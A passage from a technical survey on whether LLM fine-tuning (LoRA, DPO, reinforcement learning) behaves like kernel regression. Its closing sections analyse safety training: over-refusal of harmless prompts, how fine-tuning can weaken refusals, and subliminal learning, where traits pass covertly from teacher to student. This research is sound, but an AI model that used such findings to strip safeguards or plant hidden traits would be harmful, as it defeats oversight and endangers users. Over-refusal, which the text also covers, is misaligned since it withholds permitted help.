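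The number $\xi$ sets the size of the change. As it shrinks to zero, the target approaches the linearized model and training becomes lazy. As it grows, the pretrained weights matter less, and the problem turns into learning a single neuron from scratch. Dayi and Chen prove that gradient descent finds $u$ to any accuracy in two cases between these extremes. In one, the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and $\xi$ is a small constant times $\sqrt k$, so the change is comparable in size to the whole weight matrix. In the other, no two neurons are too similar and $\xi=1$. Even in the second case, a linearized model could not reduce its error below a fixed level.

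They also construct a case where pretraining helps greatly. Fine-tuning takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the input dimension $d$, while a broad class of algorithms needs on the order of $d^{p/2}$ queries to learn the same target from scratch, or fewer queries with extremely precise answers. Here $p$ can be arbitrarily large.

The setup differs from LoRA as practitioners use it. Dayi and Chen freeze $c$ at a random guess and train only $u$, so the nonlinearity comes from the neurons rather than from the product of two trained factors. Their model also starts with a random change of the full size $\xi$, whereas LoRA starts with no change. They also assume that $u$ is orthogonal to everything the pretrained neurons respond to, and they call this assumption crucial. The theorem shows that low-rank training can succeed outside the kernel regime, but not that adapters in language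 models train there.

### Learning rates and the infinite-width limit

Other theorists analyze LoRA in the limit of infinite width, and their conclusions depend on which other quantities grow with the width. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) keeps the rank and the number of steps fixed, roughly as practitioners do. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also fixes the number of steps but lets the rank grow.

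*LoRA+* (2024) shows that, at fixed rank, using the same learning rate for $A$ and $B$ makes feature learning inefficient in wide models, and that separate learning rates solve the problem. "Feature learning" here means that each step changes the adapters' contribution to the activations by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as the width grows. Because this definition concerns activations rather than the eNTK, the result does not show that LoRA is outside the kernel regime. But it undercuts the assumption that one matrix stays untrained, since the recommended learning rates are chosen to make learning efficient rather than to keep either matrix fixed.

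### New directions in the weights

A matrix amplifies its input by different amounts along different directions, called singular vectors, and the amounts are its singular values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the singular vectors with the largest singular values closely matched those of the pretrained matrix. After LoRA, some of them resembled none of the pretrained singular vectors. They call these intruder dimensions.

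The researchers found intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048. The number of intruder dimensions grew with the size of the fine-tuning dataset before leveling off. Shrinking their singular values after training made the models much better at predicting pretraining text and reduced accuracy on the new task only a little.

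It is tempting to read intruder dimensions as proof that LoRA has left the kernel regime, but the kernel regime predicts something similar. LoRA has to make a change about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as large as full fine-tuning and fit it into $r$ directions. For LLaMA2-7B, whose width is 4,096, the factor is 23 at rank 8, 4 at rank 256 and 1.4 at rank 2,048. A large change in a few directions is just what would produce new leading singular vectors, and the factor is close to 1 at the rank where they disappeared. (The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough guide to models trained with Adam.)

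One observation by Shuttleworth and colleagues does suggest training outside the kernel regime. They found fewer intruder dimensions when they trained only the matrix that starts at zero. In the kernel derivation, the other matrix never moves, so freezing it should make no difference.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the singular values of each layer's pretrained matrix to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder dimension appears. To test the predicted thresholds, they scaled 18 trained adapters up and down and recorded when the first intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the layers they scanned. Assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold does equally well, but the median requires measuring the thresholds first, and it cannot rank the layers by threshold, which their predictions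 do fairly well.

Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that the update stays far below the threshold in every layer. LoRA's results depend on the model. At rank 256, 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B had intruder dimensions, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Both papers examine weights and losses but don't test whether the outputs stay linear in the weight change. A direct test would put LoRA's final weights into the Taylor expansion, as Malladi and colleagues did for full fine-tuning.

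### Convergence without the kernel assumption

The kernel account was appealing partly because it explained why LoRA training works. Standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate as the weights move. The product $BA$ breaks this assumption even when the original loss satisfies it, because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix, which can grow without limit.

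*On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) proves that LoRA training converges, assuming only that the original loss is smooth and bounded below. The proof uses a learning rate that shrinks when the adapters or the gradient become large. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most of order $1/\log T$. This rate is so slow that halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps would require training to a million steps. If the adapters stay bounded, the rate improves to $1/T$. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) improves the general bound from logarithmic to polynomial in $T$ and adds guarantees for training on random batches.

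These results apply inside and outside the kernel regime, so they are not evidence for or against it. They are also weaker in one respect than the result of Jang and colleagues, because a vanishing gradient shows that training has settled but not that it has found a good solution. If both matrices were zero, for instance, the gradient would vanish whatever the loss.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

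The projection argument applies most directly to training in a random subspace, where each trainable parameter moves all the weights along a fixed random direction. Malladi and colleagues prove that this method also roughly preserves the kernel if the subspace has enough dimensions, on the order of $\log N/\epsilon^2$. The method has no second matrix to train, so the product term never arises.

*Bernoulli-LoRA* (2025) analyzes a variant of LoRA that, at each stage, randomly picks one of the two matrices to train and keeps the other fixed. Within a stage, the weight change is linear in the trained matrix, which restores the smoothness that ordinary LoRA lacks. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* applies kernel theory to the choice of which positions in a text to train through, which earlier kernel accounts of fine-tuning don't address.

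Prompt tuning trains a few artificial word vectors placed before the text, and prefix tuning adds trained vectors inside the attention layers. Both have an eNTK, because the definition works for any trainable numbers. But their gradients are not random projections of the gradient for the weights, so the argument that LoRA's kernel resembles the full one does not apply to them. Inserting new vectors can also change the model's output before training begins, which would undermine the premise that the pretrained model already has the task nearly right. Malladi and colleagues mention these methods but do not test them.

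The results on local minima and convergence rely on the product $BA$, so they don't extend to prompt or prefix tuning either. Intruder dimensions cannot occur in those methods, since they leave the weight matrices unchanged. Researchers have looked for intruder dimensions mainly in LoRA and closely related methods. Shuttleworth and colleagues found them in four LoRA variants. *VeFA* (2025) reports them for LoRA on every task it examined with RoBERTa-large, but none for its own method, which adapts the model's features.

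## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far trained models to give short answers from a fixed list. Chat and reasoning models write responses of hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), choosing each token from the whole vocabulary based on the tokens before it. Small linearization errors can therefore add up. If a linearized model overestimates the log-probability of every token by 0.01, it overestimates the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

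The objectives differ too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer or pass a set of tests. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

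Reinforcement learning is harder to describe as kernel regression because the model trains on its own output. Kernel regression uses a fixed set of training examples, but each step of reinforcement learning adds newly generated text. Even if the tangent features never changed, the weight change would combine the features of everything the model generated during the run, and what it generates depends on its training so far. Linearization could therefore hold, with fixed features, without reinforcement learning being a kernel regression on any dataset known in advance.

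### The effect of one training step

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, avoid this problem by analyzing one step at a time. They ask how a gradient step on one input $x_u$, with target $y_u$, changes the model's log-probabilities on another input $x_o$. For a single predicted token, the answer is

$$\Delta\log\pi_t(\cdot\mid x_o)=-\eta\,\mathcal A_t(x_o)\,\mathcal K_t(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal G_t(x_u,y_u)+O(\eta^2)$$

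The product is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\mathcal G_t$ is the output derivative, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token.
- $\mathcal K_t$ is the eNTK between the two inputs. It is a matrix because a change in any token's score on $x_u$ can affect any token's score on $x_o$.
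- $\mathcal A_t=I-\mathbf 1\pi_t^\top$ is the softmax term, which converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average score change, weighted by probability, because raising every score equally changes nothing.

The effects of all the tokens in a longer response add up. DPO has one such sum for the preferred response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both shrink as the model learns to separate the pair.

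Ren and Sutherland tested these ideas on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion weights, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. During supervised fine-tuning, they tracked the log-probabilities of responses that the model was not being trained to give. Rephrasings of the preferred response became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled word sequences became less likely throughout. The model also kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the training answer to a different one, which might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by borrowing material from unrelated answers.

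### Where the probability goes in DPO

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely, even though making it more likely would lower the loss. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most.

Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and can adjust each token's score independently. The table shows the probabilities before and after one gradient step of size 1 that lowers the probability of either the least likely token or the most likely one.

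| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by nine points, most of which come from B and C. If C were the preferred token, its probability would halve unless DPO's upward push on C offset the loss. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of B, C and D.

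In off-policy DPO, people or other models wrote the responses, so the rejected response often has a low probability under the model being trained, even before DPO begins. The model's own responses tend to have a higher probability, which may be one reason DPO works better on them.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during DPO, though it fell faster for the rejected ones. To find where the lost probability went, they took the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a larger rise than supervised fine-tuning gave the preferred responses, from −130 to −90.

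The theory also suggested a seemingly counterproductive remedy of training on the rejected responses as well before DPO, so that they are no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Other researchers explain the falling probabilities somewhat differently. Razin et al. (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, scored training examples by how much they contribute to the decline and found that removing the highest-scoring ones mitigated it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the decline to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and reduces it with an optimizer that penalizes curvature.

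The squeezing effect comes from the softmax and the loss. Ren and Sutherland prove that it occurs even in logistic regression, where the features never change, so it is not evidence for or against kernel behavior. The kernel determines which other responses and prompts the effect spreads to.

### A slowly changing kernel is enough

The one-step formula uses the kernel at the current weights, so it remains accurate for small steps however much the kernel has changed since pretraining. Kernel regression needs a fixed kernel because it uses the initial kernel at every step. Ren and Sutherland say that a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models. To explain a whole run, they make the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. For example, if every kernel entry tripled, training on a response would still affect its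 rephrasings more than it affected scrambled text.

They computed the kernel directly for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its overall size changed considerably during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was generally stable. The full kernel of a language model was too expensive to compute, so they used the one-step formula to derive a lower bound on its size:

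$$\frac{\|\Delta\log\pi\|_F^2}{\|\mathcal A\|_F^2\,\|\mathcal G\|_F^2}\le\eta^2\|\mathcal K\|_F^2$$

The left-hand side stayed relatively stable for each type of response, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is weak evidence, because the kernel could grow far above a stable lower bound or change direction without changing size. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) nevertheless cites the test as validation when it applies the same decomposition to models that handle images and text.

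Ren and Sutherland say their framework does not directly cover reinforcement learning methods that supervise each token separately. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where each token has its own effective learning rate and the training responses change at every iteration. The 2025 work uses a simplified model to identify harmful tokens before an update.

### Linearized policies in reinforcement learning

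In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested linearization directly in reasoning models. They put the final weights of publicly released models into the Taylor expansion around each model's starting weights, then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real and linearized models' predictions. This divergence is the average amount by which the linearized model underestimates the log-probability of what the real model would write, so zero means a perfect match.

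| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | 0.052 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.06 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised | 17.95 |

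If these are averages per token, the linearized versions of the reinforcement learning models assign typical tokens 4% to 12% less probability than the real models do. The linearized versions of the supervised models are useless as approximations, since even a model that gave equal probability to 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary, would have a divergence below 12.

However, the small linearization errors lack a baseline. Reinforcement learning may change a model's predictions only slightly on most tokens, in which case the starting model would also diverge little from the final one. If that divergence were 0.06, a linearization error of 0.05 would mean the linear approximation captured very little of the change. The researchers also report that the linearized model's token probabilities are highly correlated with the final model's, but the starting model's might be too.

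To look for changes in the features, they then computed the eNTK on 256 samples, using the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and measured each entry's relative change after training. The changes were tightly concentrated near zero with reinforcement learning, but much more spread out and often far from zero with supervised fine-tuning. The paper shows these results only as a histogram, without averages, so they cannot be compared precisely with the RoBERTa measurements. In the released models, the hidden activations also changed less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

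These results are reasonable evidence that short or moderate runs of reinforcement learning are close to linear. They are weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is inherently less linear, because the supervised and reinforcement learning models in the table differ in data, training length and usually starting point.

### Why supervised fine-tuning looks lazy in some studies

Nguyen and colleagues themselves cite earlier work, including that of Malladi and colleagues, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is nearly lazy. Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B, where a kernel built from hidden states kept its direction, also seem to support this. At least four differences could explain the conflict.

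The strictness of the metric cannot explain why the supervised models do so badly. KL divergence over a whole vocabulary is much stricter than accuracy or the cosine similarity between kernels, but the reinforcement learning models in the same table do well on it.

Step size probably contributes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$, and note that supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates. Still, Malladi and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained nearly linearly on sentiment tasks at rates of $10^{-5}$ or more. Run length also matters, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear approximation begins to fail in long reinforcement learning runs.

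The data seem the most likely main cause. RoBERTa learned to choose between words to which it already assigned a fairly high probability. DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to imitate long reasoning texts from a different model, so its outputs started much further from their target, a distance that appears in the ratio from Chizat and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains only on responses that the model already gives with some probability.

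Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, provide indirect support. They measured the fraction of stored weights that training left unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses left about 90% unchanged in one case, similar to reinforcement learning. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, similar to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The kind of data mattered more than the training objective, at least for this measure.

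A direct test would train the same model by GRPO, by supervised fine-tuning on its own correct responses, and by supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses. All three runs would need the same learning rate and number of steps, and the researchers would report linearization error as a share of the total change.

### Hard problems and long runs

Nguyen and colleagues argue that laziness limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. They call the model's underlying tendency to rely too much on what it learned first "primacy bias." If the model's features stay fixed, it should improve on problems that suit those features and make little progress on the rest.

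They first tested this on handwritten digits, where they could control what counts as hard. They pretrained a network on data in which the $i$-th most common digit appeared with frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. With $\beta=1.2$, the most common digit made up 41% of the data and the rarest 2.6%. They then trained the network by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the correct digit, on data that favored common digits, favored rare digits or treated all digits equally. Their main measure was Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

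Pass@$k$ fell when the pretrained network trained on common or evenly distributed digits. On rare digits it rose at first and then fell, as the network got steadily worse at common ones. A randomly initialized network showed no such decline. More skewed pretraining data delayed learning on rare digits, left more weights unchanged and made the initial eNTK less aligned with the rare digits' labels. In the kernel regime, poor alignment means the labels depend on directions with small eigenvalues, which training fits slowly.

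These results fit the theory, but they do not establish that the network was lazy, since slow learning and sparse updates can have other causes. Forgetting does not show that a network has left the lazy regime either. A linear model trained only on rare digits can also get worse at common ones, because each step changes its output on every input whose tangent features overlap with those of the training examples.

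The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They then sorted the problems by how often the trained model solved them and trained a new model on each difficulty level. Rewards rose substantially on the easy levels but barely on the hard ones.

Part of this result follows from the definition of difficulty. A problem counted as hard if the model still did badly on it after reinforcement learning, so the hard group was bound to contain problems that resist this kind of training.

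GRPO also provides little feedback on hard problems, whether or not the model is lazy. If all 16 sampled responses to a problem fail, none is better than average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With a 2% chance of success per response, this happens 72% of the time. The researchers found smaller gradients on harder problems, which is consistent with this explanation. To separate the two causes, they could train the linearized model on the hard problems, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did with image tasks. If it learned them as fast as the real model does, fixed features would not be the obstacle.

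Training on hard problems did preserve Pass@128 better than training on everything. These are the scores after 512 steps.

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

The gains over the untrained model are small, and each comes from a single run. In a repeat experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems again beat training on everything across all three benchmarks. But compared with no training, it lowered Pass@128 by 3.2 points on OlympiadBench and 2.2 points on MATH-500.

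When the researchers extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, Qwen's overall Pass@$k$ fell, its average accuracy on MATH-500 tended to fall, and the linear approximation began to break down. But Qwen solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved. Some improvement on those problems would occur without any learning, because the original model failed some of them by chance. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 128 times in a row more than half the time. But training on all problems did not produce the same steady improvement, which suggests that chance does not fully explain the gains.

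Nguyen and colleagues conclude that long training lets the model leave the lazy regime, learn harder problems and forget easier ones. The timing is consistent with this, but all three changes would also appear together if each grew independently with the number of steps.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of individual tokens change almost linearly with training steps during RLVR, with $R^2$ values concentrated near 0.8. This alone does not show that the model is linear in its weights, because a nonlinear model can also change at a steady rate. But the paper also reports that the weights evolve linearly. If both were exactly true, the log-probabilities would be linear in the weights along the training path. With an $R^2$ of 0.8, this is moderate support for linearization, and the remaining fifth of the variance could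 be curvature or noise.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Several studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left 68.5% to 96% of them unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. With a more careful test for equality, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. (Nguyen and colleagues list 69.5% for the supervised Klear model, but in Zhu and colleagues' table that figure belongs to the reinforcement learning stage that followed, and the supervised stage has 0.6%.)

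Kernel regression does not predict sparse updates, so finding them does not support the kernel account. The weight change in kernel regression is a sum of tangent features, which generally have nonzero entries almost everywhere. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step of GRPO, in five models from three families.

They explain the sparsity by rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, Adam typically moves a weight by about that learning rate, so a single step changes the bfloat16 value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008. About 99% of weights therefore have the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in the more precise float32 format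 and found that the sparsity vanished while performance stayed the same.

Rounding only partly explains why so many weights are unchanged at the end of a run. Common training software keeps a float32 copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate. If Adam moved a weight in the same direction for 400 steps, the total change would be 0.0012, enough to alter the stored value of any weight smaller than about 0.3. Most steps must therefore cancel out or be much smaller than the learning rate allows. Zhu and colleagues argue that a persistent bias, which depends on the pretrained model, steers updates toward particular weights. Different runs from the same model changed overlapping sets of weights. The overlap in one layer was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

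Rounding could also explain some of this overlap, because all the runs started with the same small weights, and small weights are the ones whose changes survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weight matrices without changing the model's function, and the overlap disappeared. Such a rotation changes which weights are small but not the eNTK for plain gradient descent, so the location of the visible changes is weak evidence about the kernel.

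Mukherjee and colleagues and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) both find that sparsity also declines as training continues. *Sparsity Curse* finds that reinforcement learning runs, unlike supervised runs, do not converge on shared principal directions. This is compatible with the overlap, since two runs can change the same weights in different ways.

### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, the supervised models had forgotten much more.

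A lazy regime probably doesn't explain this. If it did, models that changed less should forget less, but in a small image network the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. Changes in the activations did no better, at 0.52 to 0.55. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the *new* task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in the image network and 0.71 in the language models.

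Further experiments suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the training data. A simplified form of reinforcement learning that trains only on the model's own correct answers preserved prior knowledge about as well as GRPO. A preference method that learned from correct and incorrect answers written by others behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the image network, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions.

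The kernel account is consistent with these findings but explains only one of them. In a linearized model, a weight change affects an old input only to the extent that it overlaps with that input's tangent features, so a small change in a sensitive direction can cause more forgetting than a large change in an irrelevant one. This explains why the size of the weight change predicts forgetting so poorly. The account would explain why divergence on the new task predicts forgetting so well only if the old and new tasks depended on overlapping tangent features. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure that overlap, and they say the mechanism behind the relationship is still unknown.

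## What the kernel account implies for representations and safety training

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If this safety training were kernel regression, the pretrained weights would already determine which other requests a model learns to refuse when it is trained to refuse one.

### A refusal logit under kernel regression

A prompt's refusal logit is the log-probability that the model refuses minus the log-probability that it answers. The model refuses 12% of the time at a logit of −2 and 88% of the time at a logit of 2. Under the kernel regression formula, training changes the logit on a new prompt by a sum of the new prompt's kernel similarities to the training prompts, each multiplied by that training prompt's coefficient.

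Suppose developers train on a single harmful prompt and raise its logit from −2 to 2. If the kernel value between any prompt and itself is 1, the coefficient is 4. The logits of other prompts that also start at −2 then change as follows.

| Similarity to the training prompt | Change in logit | Logit after training | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the prompt itself) | +4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
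| 0.1 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |

This calculation doesn't account for whether a question is harmful, so the model refuses 83% of the time when asked a harmless question with a similarity of 0.9, and still answers a harmful question with a similarity of 0.1 almost as before.

Developers can correct the first mistake by adding the harmless question to the training set with a target of −2. The coefficients then become about 21 for the harmful prompt and −19 for the harmless one. A third prompt with similarities of 0.9 to the harmful prompt and 0.8 to the harmless one ends up at 1.8, and a prompt with those similarities reversed ends up at −2.2. So a fixed kernel can separate very similar prompts, but the weight change is 2.3 times as long as before, which would make the linear approximation's error about five times as large. Safety training that has to separate such prompts is therefore more likely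 to leave the lazy regime than training that only makes a model more cautious overall.

### Three senses of "unchanged"

When researchers write that fine-tuning barely changes a model, they may mean its tangent features, hidden representations or behavior. The two-weight model $f(x)=abx$, whose hidden activation is $ax$, shows that some of these can change while others stay the same.

| Change in the weights | Kernel value at $x=1$ | Hidden activation | Output |
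|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ from 0.1 to about 0.3, $b$ near 10 | nearly fixed | triples | triples |
| $b$ from 1 to 3, with $a=1$ frozen | fixed (only $b$ is trainable) | fixed | triples |
| $a$ from 1 to 2, $b$ from 1 to 0.5 | 2 to 4.25 | doubles | fixed |

A lazy model can change its behavior a great deal and keep its earlier capabilities. In the refusal example with one training prompt, the weight change has length 4, in units where each prompt's tangent features have length 1. If the score of a particular word midway through a harmful answer also has tangent features of length 1, and their cosine with the weight change is 0.01, training moves that score by only 0.04. The model now refuses most of the time, but once it has begun an answer, it would continue much as it did before training.

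Lazy safety training need not be superficial. The capability survived in the example because its tangent features hardly overlapped with the weight change, and training aimed at the capability itself would overlap with them. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted task vectors from CLIP, the linearized model lost more accuracy on the target task than the ordinary one did. A linear model also does not make refusals easier to remove than to install. Moving the first prompt's logit back from 2 to −2 takes a coefficient of −4, the same size as the original, and reverses the earlier shift in similar prompts' logits by the same amount. If a safety-trained model reverts after far less training than it took to make it safe, a fixed kernel alone would not explain the difference.

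Training can also be superficial without being lazy, for example if it changes the tangent features that control refusal but leaves everything else unchanged. Whether safety training is superficial depends on how much of the old capability someone could recover, which has to be determined by testing that capability.

### Thin changes over retained capabilities

Several early studies found that fine-tuning makes small changes inside a model. According to *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced "wrappers", localized weight changes in later layers that left most pretrained capabilities intact. The same paper cites Qi and colleagues' finding that alignment mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response. The example above shows this pattern, since the decision to refuse changes but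 the rest of the answer does not.

The best-known case comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined GPT-2 before and after DPO trained it to avoid toxic text. DPO left in place the weight vectors that promote toxic words, and every group of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. The model still produced less toxic text, which the paper attributes to the combined effect of many tiny changes.

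The kernel account makes such a result unsurprising. If 100 million weights each move by 0.00001 in the direction that raises an output, and the output's gradient averages 0.004 in magnitude per weight, the output rises by 4. But the study compared only weights, not tangent features. It also attributed the drop in toxicity to weaker activation of a few toxic vectors, an explanation that *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found incomplete. The finding that the vectors survive does not depend on that explanation.

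*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which used synthetic data to control what counted as unsafe, also found small weight changes. Safety training altered the feed-forward layers just enough to send unsafe inputs into directions that the weights map to zero. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the activations, and the model became less sensitive to small variations in unsafe inputs. So the hidden representations of unsafe inputs changed noticeably even though the weights changed little. A fixed kernel would allow this, as the first row of the table shows. But the drop in sensitivity gives some reason to doubt that the tangent features stayed fixed, because a layer that maps an input to zero also passes on less of the signal that later layers' gradients depend on.

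These studies, along with repeated findings that later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, support the view that safety training often leaves earlier capabilities in place. They do not establish that the training was lazy.

### Gradients in safety-tuned chat models

No published study appears to have compared the full eNTK of a language model before and after safety training. How the kernel account applies to safety training must therefore be inferred indirectly from measurements on classification, general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Short reinforcement learning runs looked close to linear, which gives the account some support, but the rewards in those runs were for correct mathematics and code, not refusals.

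The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from work on over-refusal, the tendency of safety-tuned models to reject harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-7B-it and two Llama-2 chat models on a mixture of harmful, harmless and over-refused prompts. They examined how a gradient step on the harmful prompts changes the refusal margin of an over-refused prompt, which is the log-probability of a given refusal minus that of a given helpful answer. This margin is essentially the refusal logit, and to first order, its predicted change is a sum of kernel terms.

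They first measured how concentrated the gradients are in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, ten directions held 78% of the gradients' total squared length. The share was 57% when the same refusals were paired with harmless prompts and 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers, so the shared wording of refusals accounts for only part of the concentration. In kernel terms, the ten largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the harmful prompts' loss gradients make up 78% of the eigenvalue total. Gradient descent fits directions with large eigenvalues first, so a model should learn a general tendency to refuse before it learns the exceptions.

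The three models' refusal margins responded less predictably. At five checkpoints during training, Chen and colleagues took one step along the average gradient of 200 harmful prompts and recorded how the margins of 200 over-refused prompts changed. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.24 for the smaller Llama model, 0.35 for the larger one and 0.37 for Gemma. The first-order prediction therefore explained at most 14% of the variance in the ranks, which is poor given that the approximation should be most accurate over a single step.

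Curvature or rounding may be the cause. The researchers trained in bfloat16, and if they took the test steps in the same format, rounding errors could be larger than the changes they were trying to predict. Repeating the test in float32 with several step sizes would separate the two explanations. Even a perfect correlation would confirm linearization over only one step.

An intervention by Chen and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence that overlapping gradients matter. They removed the part of the over-refused prompts' training gradients that lay in the ten refusal directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had lowered the average refusal margin by 0.24 to 0.31, and the intervention lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.06. The overlap seems to contribute to over-refusal without being its main cause.

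*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) uses gradient steps on single examples to derive how refusal training shapes a model's activations. The derivation leaves out interactions between examples in a batch, Adam's rescaling of gradients, and the accumulation of many steps. A change in the kernel would show up in that accumulation.

### Subliminal learning

Texts can be similar under the kernel without being similar in meaning. Two texts on unrelated subjects can have overlapping tangent features, so training on one could change how the model responds to the other. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, looks like an extreme case.

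*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. When asked about animals, the student often expresses the same preference as the teacher. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

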